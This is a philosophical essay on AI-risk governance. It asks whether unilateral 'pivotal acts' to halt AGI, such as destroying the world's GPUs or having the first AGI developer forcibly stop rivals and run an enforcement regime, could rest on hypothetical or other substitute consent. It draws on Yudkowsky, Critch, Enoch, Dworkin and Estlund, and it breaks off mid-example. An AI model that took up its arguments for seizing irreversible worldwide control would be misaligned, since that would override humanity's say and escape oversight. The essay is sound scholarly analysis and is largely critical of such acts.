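# Hypothetical, Tacit and Retrospective Consent to Irreversible World-Altering Action

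## What is a decisive action to stop AGI, and why ask whether humanity consented?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is a single large action that ends the period in which someone could destroy humanity with AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and others fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will kill everyone unless its builders first solve the "alignment" problem of making it do what they intend. If this fear is justified, someone may have to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and some of these writers think whoever does so will have no time to ask permission.

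Such an act would change the lives of everyone alive and everyone born later, and almost none of them would have agreed to it. Philosophers, lawyers and political theorists have long used ideas of consent under which people can count as having agreed to something without being asked beforehand. The subject here is whether any of those ideas could apply to an act on this scale.

### The pivotal act

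Yudkowsky set out the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *Pivotal act* applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky calls it a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

He illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences (AI systems far beyond human ability), some red and some black, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raises the red share of the remaining aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. A worldwide stop to AGI development corresponds to another card he imagines, a joker that permanently keeps any ace from being drawn.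 He writes that the joker would matter enormously but would not necessarily be good.

"Pivotal" originally covered both world-saving and world-ending events, including an AI wiping out humanity. In November 2021 an editor revised the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers had come to use the term. A pivotal act now has to be good, and the bad events are called "existential catastrophes". This matters for questions of consent because anyone who calls an action a pivotal act has already granted that it turned out well, which is often what is in dispute.

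Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that somebody will need to take a decisive action. AI chips are everywhere and better algorithms keep being published, so he estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stop completely worldwide. Building a weak, harmless AI does not help either, since everyone else can still build a strong one. He concludes that whoever first has AGI must use it to take some very large action that prevents the others from building theirs.

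His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train AI. He says he does not advocate this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need, and partly because he expects every real candidate to lie outside what people can politely discuss. It is the best-known example of a pivotal act, and he has not publicly proposed one he prefers.

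*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for any delay of a few years or decades. In the discussion under the post, some readers object to the concept itself. One critic compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many overlapping protections, and for which a heroic intervention in the control room is a poor substitute. A defender replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of decisive acts in the past shows little, and that a short delay can count if someone has a plan to use the extra years to achieve lasting safety. The critic's point seems stronger to me as advice about where to put most of one's effort than as proof that no emergency could call for a single act.

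### A shared process instead of a single act

The most common moral objection is that a small group should not have so much control over everyone's future. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, reports hearing it often, and he accepts much of it in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, and he thinks it morally imperative that no small group directly decide how the future goes. But he sees no such collaboration, so he thinks the task falls to whoever is there when the moment comes, and that they should afterwards hand the larger decisions back to some better process.

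Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, attacked the plan more directly in two 2022 posts. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* responds to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They reasoned that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would replace "the first group" with "the world" in the second, but he denies that the conclusion follows. He argues that a company close to AGI will be able to show startling capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

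Critch adds that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Rival laboratories that fear sabotage will race harder and take more risks, and a laboratory that recruits people willing to break into other people's property has reason to worry about its own staff. He thinks humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build it.

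Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes an alternative he calls a pivotal process. Several states and companies could each set up part of a protective system, such as a network able to shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. The outcome might be as large as that of a pivotal act, but it would arrive piecemeal, and no single institution would have imposed it. Critch claims only that this is safer and more practical to attempt, not that it will succeed.

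Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounds gentler because it is vague. He asked who would run the shutdown network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. His objection is strong where consent is concerned. Each government that builds its share of Critch's system has agreed to do so, while a lone actor has no such agreement, but the system must also cover the countries that refuse.

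Adam Scherlis, replying to Critch's earlier post, saw the disagreement as a more practical one about whether institutions can be persuaded to care about the risk of extinction. People who favour a pivotal act imagine a world like the present one, in which they are worried about extinction and most organisations are not. Telling them that the matter belongs to the United Nations is no help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. He observed that people who think institutions can be persuaded mostly do not favour acting alone.

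Much therefore depends on how fast governments can agree. In the comments on Soares's essay, one participant argued that humanity may have only one to five years between AI that rivals top scientists and AI that far surpasses them, too little time to build new institutions by slow consensus. Another replied that states can reach arms control agreements in less than five years: Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, and the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it has no system for verifying compliance, and a ban on AGI could hardly work without one.

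MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) wrote that the world needs to stop the race and that this will require international coordination. Its newsletter *Announcing* (2026) presents a sample treaty for a global halt and compares four ways of governing AI, finding that only a halt avoids an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The comparison is an advocate's own assessment, but the halt it supports would be a treaty signed by governments.

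Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that MIRI's early plan to build a benevolent AI and use it to take over the world was bad even given the arguments available at the time. In the comments, one participant said that MIRI is still working on a pivotal act, namely the international ban, and that people wrongly take the term to mean "take over the world". Another replied that MIRI had once thought any such act required AGI, and quoted a companion Arbital article's admission that an AGI built to carry out tasks on command would constantly tempt its users.

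Steven Byrnes, who described his comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy, defended the old plan by comparing it with a democratic international project to build superintelligence. Such a project, he argued, would probably still expose the world to a dire risk that most of the world does not want, and if it waited for global consensus, someone else would build superintelligence first. This is the hardest point for anyone who objects to a pivotal act on grounds of consent, since AI developers did not ask humanity either.

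### The halt, its act and its regime

In the case considered here, called the halt, a single actor stops advanced AI development worldwide and keeps it stopped, without authorization from any government or international body. The actor could be a company, a state or a small group, and the argument doesn't depend on the method, as long as it works. The halt raises more questions of consent than a treaty that every government had freely joined.

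The halt has two parts. The act stops development, and the regime is the continuing enforcement that keeps it stopped. Without the regime, the act achieves little, since manufacturers can rebuild chips and researchers can find algorithms that need fewer of them. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an essay that argues for regulation in place of a pivotal act, says people are safe only if nobody can ever build a powerful unaligned AI. A commenter on Critch's first post asked what the successful team is supposed to do the next day, when every government on Earth regards it as an enemy. Any answer has to describe a regime. Arbital's list of borderline cases includes one, a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies.

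Enforcement matters just as much if governments agree to stop AGI by signing a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some nations might reject a ban and proceed anyway, and they call for monitoring and strict enforcement. The governments that sign can be said to have consented, but those that do not would also live under the ban.

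Consent to the act is therefore different from consent to the regime that enforces it. Suppose a tenant cuts the power to a whole block of flats because the wiring has caught fire. The neighbours may thank him without agreeing that he should keep the only key to the switch room for the next thirty years. Even if the act is useless without a regime, people who want the halt can still disagree about the terms. One person might accept five years of enforcement and reject fifty, and another might accept enforcement by an elected body and reject it from the company that carried out the act. Their approval of the act doesn't show which terms they accept.

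### What consent does

Consent is a power to make permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. A dentist who drills a willing patient's tooth does nothing wrong, but if she drills the tooth of someone who has refused, she assaults him, even if he needed the treatment. Consenting to something is also different from wanting it. A man may hope that his sister will sell the house they own together, but she still needs his agreement before she sells it.

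Philosophers differ on why this power matters. David Enoch, for instance, distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from nonalienation, which is being treated in line with one's deep commitments. There is broader agreement on the conditions under which consent is valid, and the halt strains all of them:

- **Capacity.** The person must be able to understand and decide. Children cannot consent to something of this size, and people not yet born cannot consent to anything.
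- **Information.** The person must know what the act involves. Here that includes contested forecasts about AI, and an actor who relies on surprise cannot explain the plan to everyone beforehand.
- **Freedom to refuse.** A "no" must be possible without a penalty that makes the choice a sham, and it must be able to change what happens. An actor who will go ahead whatever the answer has only announced a decision.
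- **A definite object.** Permission is for something in particular. "Keep us safe from AI" leaves open who enforces the halt, for how long and with what powers.

An advocate might reply that no consent is necessary. Someone who pulls a drunk driver out of the car before he reaches a crowd does not need the driver's permission, and on this view nobody has a right to build a machine that may kill everyone. The analogy is reasonable for a developer who is about to build such a machine, if the danger is as clear as the driver's condition. It fits badly for bystanders with a complaint, such as a hospital that loses its computing equipment or a patient whose treatment would have come out of AI research. A right to stop the driver also does not include a right to govern the road from then on, and the regime claims something close to that.

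Whether the halt is justified, whether people consented to it, and whether the actor is legitimate are separate questions. An act is justified if the reasons in its favour, taken together, are good enough. People have consented to it if they gave permission. An actor is legitimate if it has the standing to make decisions of that kind and to expect others to comply. If a man pulls down an absent neighbour's barn to stop a fire from reaching the town, he may be justified even though the neighbour never consented and he has no authority over the barn. A fire chief acting under the town's laws would have that authority even if the neighbour protested. If the neighbour had agreed to a demolition that served no purpose, the neighbour's consent would have been its only justification.

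The advocates' central argument, that otherwise everyone dies, is meant to show that the action is justified. If its premises hold, it may well succeed, and a lack of consent would not by itself defeat it. But people who act justifiably can still owe compensation, as the man with the barn presumably owes his neighbour a new one. The argument also depends on forecasts that many informed people reject, and it persuades only those who share them. Valid consent would make the action permissible without first settling the dispute about AI. It would also bear on the regime's legitimacy, since governments commonly base their claim to rule on the consent of the governed.

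### Permission that nobody can take back

People can usually withdraw their consent. A volunteer can leave a drug trial, a lodger can give notice, and most treaties have a withdrawal procedure. Being able to withdraw makes up for a good deal of ignorance at the start, because someone who agreed without quite knowing what would happen can change her mind once she finds out.

Consent can be valid even if it cannot be withdrawn after the act. A living kidney donor can change her mind only until the operation begins, yet organ donation is considered permissible. Because she cannot reverse her decision later, doctors hold her consent to a higher standard, giving her fuller information and time to reconsider. Consent to an irreversible act must therefore be obtained entirely beforehand, but the actor who halts AGI asks no one.

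The act and the regime that make up the halt are irreversible in different ways. Nobody can undo the act, because even if the chips return, the years without them will have included deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The regime could in principle end at any time, but it is designed so that no single country or company can leave, because one defector with enough computing power would defeat it. Humanity could at most withdraw collectively, and only through a procedure that the enforcer permits or is too weak to prevent.

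Advocates of a halt can answer part of this objection by pointing out that extinction is more irreversible than any halt, and that survivors under a bad regime could still hope to change it. That is a good reason to prefer a halt if those are the only two options. But it doesn't show that anyone has consented to one, and it weakens as extinction becomes less likely or other ways of avoiding it appear.

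By definition, then, the halt lacks actual consent, which is permission that a person gives by word or sign before or during the act. Three substitutes might take its place. Hypothetical consent is permission that people did not give but would have given under stated conditions, such as understanding the danger. Tacit consent is permission that people give by silence or inaction when silence is a genuine way of agreeing. Retrospective consent is approval that comes after the act and that someone then claims as authority for it.

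## Can agreement that people would have given stand in for agreement they gave?

A patient arrives unconscious at an emergency room, and only a blood transfusion can save her life. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, but she cannot consent. Most people think the doctor may go ahead anyway, because the patient would have agreed if she had been awake.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with this patient and adds a harder case, in which the person refuses. A man is about to walk onto a bridge he doesn't know is unstable. A bystander sees the danger but shares no language with him, and an interpreter would arrive too late, so she holds him back by force while he protests. If he had known the bridge was unstable, he would have consented or changed his plans, and this too seems to make the restraint permissible.

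An advocate of the halt can argue in the same way that hardly anyone wants to die, so people who understood the danger from AGI would want someone to stop it, and an actor who does so unasked gives them what they would have asked for. The strength of this analogy depends on why hypothetical consent counts for the patient and the man at the bridge, and some philosophers doubt that it counts even in those cases.

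### A contract nobody made

The best-known objection arose in a dispute about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own talents and tastes. He argues for certain principles on the ground that these people would choose them. Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one.

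An actual contract is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if one of them misjudged his own interest, but an imagined contract is no such reason. Dworkin's example is a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One proposes to throw the hand in, and another refuses because she knows she is about to win. She would certainly have accepted the proposal if someone had raised it before the game. Dworkin thinks the fact that she would have agreed shows only that throwing in the hand is fair and sensible. If she could answer that point, the other player would have no further argument based on what she would have agreed to.

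He also gives the case of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday. A regime is unfair in the same way if it holds people for decades to terms they would have accepted in the first frightened week, especially if researchers have since found a way to build AGI safely.

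Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient. If there is every reason to think that the patient would have agreed to a transfusion, this helps to justify it, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it. He was already disposed to agree when the doctor made the decision, so he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". In the case of the halt, the exception covers people who already want someone to stop AGI by whatever means, but not anyone who would have said no.

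### Enoch's two worries

Enoch divides the case against hypothetical consent into two worries, one of which is that consent is a power that takes effect only when someone uses it. Similarly, a thirsty person gains nothing from water that would have been there under other conditions, and a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal.

The other worry is that hypothetical consent does no work even where it seems to. The patient would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to go on living and cares about people and projects. Those facts already seem to be reasons for the doctor to treat her. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. For the patient, it runs as follows:

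1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

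Enoch combines these worries into a dilemma, using Jeremy Waldron's distinction between will-based and reason-based theories of consent. If hypothetical consent is supposed to matter because it engages the person's will, it fails, because she has not exercised her will. If it is supposed to matter because it points to good reasons, those reasons are enough without it.

Enoch grants the argument up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures might make it soluble. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, solubility explains that effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, felt a duty to her family, trusted doctors blindly or wanted to finish a philosophy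 paper. If the doctor may proceed whichever of these it was, the relevant fact is that she would have consented. Her reasons for consenting also need not be the doctor's. The doctor may care nothing about the paper and still have a reason to act, because the patient would have agreed.

This reply works better for some imagined conditions than for others. Imagining that an unconscious patient is conscious leaves her own reasons unchanged. Imagining that someone is rational is more problematic, because asking what a rational person would agree to may already amount to asking what there is good reason to do. The claim that any rational person would accept the halt to avoid extinction has this problem. If everyone will otherwise die, that is a direct reason for the halt, and imagined agreement adds nothing to it. An advocate who wants hypothetical consent to carry some weight of its own has to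 say what actual people, with their existing attachments, would agree to if they knew the facts.

### Five patients

To find out which facts about a person matter, Enoch compares five patients who all need a transfusion to survive. Two are awake and refuse. One is a Christian Scientist, whose religion, as Enoch describes it, forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Two more are unconscious and would have refused, one for each of these reasons. The fifth is unconscious and would gladly have agreed.

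Enoch is confident that the doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious patient who fears needles. He is unsure about the others, but he is sure that treating either Christian Scientist is morally worse than treating the corresponding patient with the phobia. Hypothetical answers cannot explain this difference between the two unconscious patients, since both would have refused if awake and, he stipulates, both would have accepted if rational. Nor does the difference depend on whether they are glad afterwards.

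His explanation is that the refusals differ in depth. The patient who fears needles would probably like to be rid of the fear and regards it as something that happens to him. The Christian Scientist endorses her refusal, and her faith is part of who she takes herself to be. Treating her is an assault on her self, even after she loses consciousness. When the patient who fears needles passes out, the main obstacle to treating him is gone.

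People's refusals of the halt would differ in the same way. Someone might dismiss warnings about AI because the subject frightens her, and wish she could think about it calmly. Overriding her refusal is rather like treating the patient who fears needles. Someone else might have spent his life opposing unelected power and believe that no emergency entitles one company to decide for the world. The halt may save his life, but it violates one of his deepest commitments. Enoch remarks in a footnote that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. An actor that relied on the depth of people's commitments to justify the halt would have to make that diagnosis for some eight billion people.

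What a person would say can also conflict with her commitments. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist, as sincere as any, who would have given in and asked for the transfusion if he had been awake and facing death. Enoch finds the case unclear. He suggests that it differs from the cases of both the steadfast believer and the ordinary patient, so that the commitment and the hypothetical request each have some moral weight. Some people might similarly agree to a halt in a panic, against principles they hold in calmer times.

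### Who has the last word

The five cases concern nonalienation, which means being treated in line with one's deep commitments. Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a different example. Suppose that his daughter, worried about his health, keeps the salt from him at dinner. He appreciates her concern but insists on having it. Her refusal threatens none of his deep commitments, but it still infringes his autonomy, because he should have the last say over his own food.

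Enoch tests whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent by asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent satisfies the same concern. It can satisfy a concern for nonalienation, because a doctor can treat a patient in line with her commitments without asking her, but it cannot satisfy a concern for sovereignty. If a decision is a father's to make and he has made it, whether he would have decided otherwise under other conditions has no bearing on whether his daughter respects it.

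He considers a complicating case in which a composer seems to have made a mistake in her score. An editor who corrects it in her absence may be respecting her sovereignty. If she is present and insists that it is no mistake, the editor can try to persuade her, and may even change the score out of loyalty to her deeper musical aims, but he can't claim that changing it respects her sovereignty.

Sovereignty is therefore no obstacle, or a much smaller one, to treating the unconscious patients, while the conscious ones can assert it. In this respect humanity resembles the composer in the room, because people are awake, anyone can ask them, and some already say no.

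Enoch applies the distinction to politics, where he thinks both concerns matter and sovereignty is especially important. Suppose two sides reach an impasse and one coerces the other. Enoch calls it ludicrous to think that this doesn't threaten the coerced side's liberty because they would accept the policy under suitable conditions. A dictatorship that suited all its subjects' deep commitments would have something in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that accounts that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

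The objection from sovereignty applies most directly to the regime, which claims to govern what people everywhere may build. It has less force against the act of stopping the developer. Building AGI, like driving drunk and unlike salting one's dinner, is not one person's decision alone, so stopping the developer does not violate his sovereignty. But that makes AGI everyone's decision, and a lone actor who stops the developer takes that decision away from everyone else, just as the developer does. The objection therefore counts against both of them, and it does not show that either has consent.

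Enoch allows that other reasons may sometimes override sovereignty and make a normally forbidden act permissible. He also thinks hypothetical consent can make an act less wrong without making it right. In his example, someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think a punch is worse if the other fighter never agreed to the bout. If the halt fitted most people's deep commitments, they might likewise have less of a complaint against the actor.

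### Justification without permission

In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Cynthia Stark (2000) says she thinks critics misunderstand the purpose of hypothetical consent, which can show that a political principle is justified but not that anyone may enforce it. If idealised people would choose a principle under suitable conditions, actual people have a reason to follow it willingly, and the principle is legitimate in her sense. But this doesn't oblige them to obey a state that adopts it, and without that obligation the state may not force them. Her example is a man who weeds her garden unasked and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to the price. Even if he is right about that, he has no right to extract the money. "Only actual consent sanctions coercion," she writes, though she allows that a state's right to enforce may rest on something other than consent.

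An advocate of the halt could use this view to argue that a ban on building AGI is a good rule that people have reason to follow voluntarily. But the view would not give anyone the right to impose the rule on a laboratory that breaks it, so the advocate would need a further justification for that. Rawls proposes a natural duty to support just institutions that already exist and apply to us, but a lone actor could hardly appeal to that duty on the first day of their regime.

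Others give hypothetical consent a still smaller role. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that whatever makes a thing worthy of consent is what matters morally, which leaves hypothetical consent as, at most, evidence of good reasons. Enoch compares this to a believer who asks what Jesus would do. She may use the question to find out what is right without thinking that Jesus's choice makes it right. Waking a sleeping passenger at the last stop may be similar, since the likelihood that he would agree is a sign that a gentle touch is harmless. Enoch thinks that in other cases hypothetical consent is more than evidence.

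An actor who cites hypothetical agreement as evidence for the halt also has to count hypothetical disagreement. If well-informed people would refuse the halt, that is some reason to think the case for it is weaker than the actor believes.

Arthur Kuflik holds, against Thomson, that hypothetical consent can matter even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for anything. Enoch agrees, but objects that Kuflik never explains how following a decision that a person should have made, but didn't, respects her authority. Kuflik's point applies better to choosing a method than to deciding whether to act. A surgeon who must operate at once and has two equally safe techniques should use the one the patient would have preferred. Similarly, an actor already set on a halt would have reason to choose the version that people would mind least, perhaps a shorter one that spares hospital computers. People's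 likely wishes would then affect the form of the halt but would not authorize it.

### Refusals that do not count

The theory most useful to an advocate of the halt is David Estlund's theory of normative consent. It concerns authority, by which he means the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) points out that, in the traditional view, consent creates authority only if it meets certain standards, such as being informed and uncoerced, whereas a refusal blocks authority however bad the motives behind it. He proposes that a refusal can be void too. If it would be wrong to refuse to accept someone's authority, then in some cases the refuser is under it just as if he had consented.

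Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse, and Estlund finds it implausible that he could escape the duty to obey by behaving despicably. The duty also covers instructions that are not the best ones. If she sends him for bandages when he rightly thinks that fresh water should come first, he should normally still fetch the bandages.

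Estlund argues that if a person's refusal would have been void, she loses nothing important by not being asked, because the chance to refuse would have given her only a choice without moral effect. He is replying to the objection that someone who never had the chance to consent has not wrongly refused anything. His reply would suit an actor who needs secrecy. On this reasoning, the actor need not ask for consent and may ignore any refusals. The actor's authority would even survive some mistakes.

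But Estlund's theory sets aside a refusal only if refusing is wrong. Joe's refusal is wrong because he can see the wreckage, the attendant has training and a recognised position, and the task ends when the injured are safe. People who refuse the actor's authority over AGI may think that the danger is small, that governments could still agree a treaty, or that this actor cannot be trusted with such power. If any of these is a decent reason, their refusal is permissible and still counts.

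Edmundson (2011) argues that normative consent keeps too few of the virtues of real consent to explain why citizens should obey a state. Estlund replied in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*. Hall, in a dissertation, objects that normative consent would bind people to whichever procedure yields the best decisions, whether or not it is democratic. That worry applies to an actor that claims the right to rule because it understands AI better than everyone else. The case closest to the halt is in Maring's *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (2017), where a group faces a disaster and a capable leader seizes control and gives the right orders. The members ought to follow her orders because the orders are right. But Maring rejects theories, including normative consent, on which she can gain rightful authority without any act by the members.

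Even if normative consent succeeds, it permits less than the halt requires. Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals are still binding. A woman who has often borrowed a friend's car may be wrong to refuse him hers for a trip to the cinema, but he still may not take it. A wrongful refusal of sex still forbids it. By contrast, a flatmate who never lets the other play the stereo eventually loses the right to object. Estlund admits that he has no criterion to separate these cases. He notes, however, that a void refusal of authority only gives the refuser a duty to obey, and does not by itself permit anyone to do anything to her.

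In a later handbook chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund suggests that the limit exists because people have a weightier interest in not being liable to interference than in not having duties. He calls the deeper explanation an unanswered question. As things stand, the limit prevents the theory from justifying the halt, which relies on force from the start. An engineer might have a duty to stop work when the actor tells her to, but if she carries on, nothing in the theory entitles the actor to wreck her laboratory.

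In one of Estlund's cases, a dog has settled in a neighbour's yard, and the neighbour spitefully forbids its owner to fetch it. If the dog will soon leave, the refusal still bars entry. If the dog or some people will die unless the owner goes in, Estlund leaves the question open. An advocate of the halt would say that people will die, but then the danger may be what permits entry. Jorgensen Bolinger observes in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that saving a life can make it permissible to borrow someone's mug without permission, for reasons other than the owner's consent. Estlund calls the distinctive part of his theory anti-voluntarist because it denies moral effect to certain exercises of the will. An actor who relied on it would be claiming that humanity had no right to refuse, not that humanity would have said yes.

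### The colleague's book

Japa Pallikkathayil describes a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent it if you just took it. You can be quite sure she would say yes and still wrong her by taking the book without asking. Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to ask instead what an ideal adviser would recommend that others do to her, given how she actually is. An adviser who knew about the resentment would presumably tell you not to take the book.

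Governments could easily be in the colleague's position. A government might sign a treaty to halt AGI and yet regard an unannounced attack on its data centres as an act of war, so its willingness to sign is poor evidence that it would consent to a halt imposed that way. The hypothetical question has to include the manner of the act, so it should be whether people would agree to let one actor stop AGI without asking them.

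People can give actual consent in advance for circumstances that may never arise, which Stark distinguishes from hypothetical consent. A woman who promises to drive a friend to the airport if his car is still in the repair shop has really agreed, even if the car is fixed in time. A colleague who says "take whatever you need when I'm away" has really given permission. Voters and parliaments could in principle do the same for an emergency halt by saying who may act and under what conditions. Nobody would then need to guess what they would have said.

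### Does urgency make humanity like the man at the bridge?

The bystander at the bridge has no time to explain, through no fault of her own, and the man would accept the fact she wants to convey as soon as he understood it. Her interference is also brief, and when the interpreter arrives, the man can hear the warning and reconsider.

Warnings about AGI have been public for years, and many people have heard them and remain unconvinced. A worldwide halt would take long preparation, and an actor that spent months preparing could have used some of that time to ask people. If it kept silent to protect its plan, it caused the lack of time to ask. A surgeon who foresees a choice during an operation and doesn't mention it beforehand can't later justify deciding alone by saying the patient was unconscious.

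An advocate could answer that asking people for consent would alert the laboratories the actor means to stop. This is a serious problem for a detailed proposal, but a request for general permission need not reveal the date or method. Citizens can authorize surprise factory inspections, for example, without learning when any will happen.

An appeal to urgency is more convincing if the danger appears suddenly. Suppose the actor learns on Monday that a laboratory will switch on a lethal system on Wednesday. Nobody can consult humanity in two days, so the bridge is a fair comparison for shutting that system down. The comparison doesn't justify keeping everyone else's machines off for decades, because once the immediate danger has passed, people can hear the evidence and decide, as the man can when the interpreter comes.

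The bridge example comes loosely from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill allows others to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, because he does not want to fall into the river, but only if they know the bridge is unsafe and have no time to warn him. If there is a danger but no certainty, they should warn him and let him judge the risk. The danger from AGI is uncertain. Mill's condition applies to risks that people take with their own lives, so it gives a laboratory that endangers everyone little protection from interference. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone else, given the same warning, would judge the risk as the actor does.

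### Refusals that rest on a mistake

Some people who refuse the halt will be wrong about the facts. A serious mistake can make consent void. In an example from Estlund, permission to borrow a car is arguably void if the owner doesn't know that the borrower has no driving licence, but perhaps not if the owner doesn't know that the borrower will retune the radio. It seems fair to hold refusals to a similar standard. The man at the bridge objects to being stopped because he wrongly believes the bridge is sound, so his objection may be void too.

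A void refusal is still not an agreement. If a woman refuses to sell her house because she wrongly believes the buyer is a swindler, her mistake does not transfer the house to him. At most it gives him a reason to correct her and ask again.

Many people would also refuse the halt even after any factual mistakes were corrected. Someone who has never heard that AI might cause extinction, and who would change her mind at once on hearing why, is much like the man at the bridge. Someone who has read the arguments and thinks extinction very unlikely may also be mistaken, but no one can prove it to him now, as one could by showing the man a cracked beam. The actor can discount his refusal only by treating its own forecast as settled, and the forecast is what they disagree about. Someone who accepts the forecast may still refuse because she prefers a treaty or distrusts the actor, and she has made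 no factual mistake that the actor could correct.

Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* argues that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate part in causing it. If an AI company hid evidence of danger from the public, the same reasoning would weaken any refusals that resulted, but it would not turn them into permission for whoever discovered the concealment. That person could publish the evidence and ask people again, unless the danger was too close to wait for an answer.

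## Can humanity's hypothetical agreement to halting AGI be specified?

Whatever force hypothetical consent has, a claim about it must be definite enough to be true or false, and "humanity would agree to the halt" is not. It becomes definite only when someone has settled five things:

1. The parties. They might be living adults only, or they might include children and people not yet born.
2. Their information. People who know only that AI is dangerous may answer differently from people who also know who would enforce the halt.
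3. The idealisation. The imagined people may keep their present fears and loyalties, or reason without error, or not know their own age and country.
4. The option and its alternative. A five-year pause, a permanent ban, a treaty and one company's rule are different proposals, and each looks better against certain extinction than against slow, regulated development.
5. The decision rule. Unless everybody gives the same answer, something has to turn many answers into one, such as unanimity, a majority, an average or the strongest objection.

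An advocate who leaves any of these unspecified can adjust it after seeing the answer. Researchers studying another planetary-scale intervention have already run into this problem.

### Consent to cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. Like the halt, it would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. Researchers often say it needs the consent of the people it affects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong (2016) asks what such consent could mean.

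Explicit consent, in which each person actually agrees, seems practically impossible to Wong on this scale, and it would require agreement from people who do not exist yet. Hypothetical consent avoids these difficulties, and he calls it perhaps the easiest kind to put into practice. But any legitimacy it gives a decision comes from the imagined conditions and reasoners, so real people would have to find those acceptable. Wong finds it hard to see how they all could, because changing the climate bears on people's ideas of a good life and a good society, and reasonable people hold incompatible ideas of both. The same is true of halting or permitting AGI, which might remake human life.

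Wong also criticises treating explicit consent as the only kind. He traces this to a belief in participatory democracy, where decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them take part. Someone who believes in representative government may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer made roughly this shift between 2009, when they proposed informed consent as a rule for geoengineering research, and 2013, when they replaced it with decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected.

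Wong describes two ways to choose a model of consent and does not favor either. One starts from a theory of the best political order. The other starts from the context, meaning the technology in question and the political beliefs of the people it affects. If practicality dominates the contextual approach, an actor can reduce the consent it needs by making people harder to ask, and an actor who halted AGI by surprise would qualify for the most lenient standard. Giving full weight to people's political beliefs would limit this problem, since few people believe that one unelected actor should decide for the world.

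### Two people and one gamble

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the settings. Without AGI, a 30-year-old man expects to live 50 more years and an 80-year-old woman expects 8. If someone builds AGI, it kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise gives the man and the woman 100 more years each, so each can expect 100 × (1 − *p*) more years.

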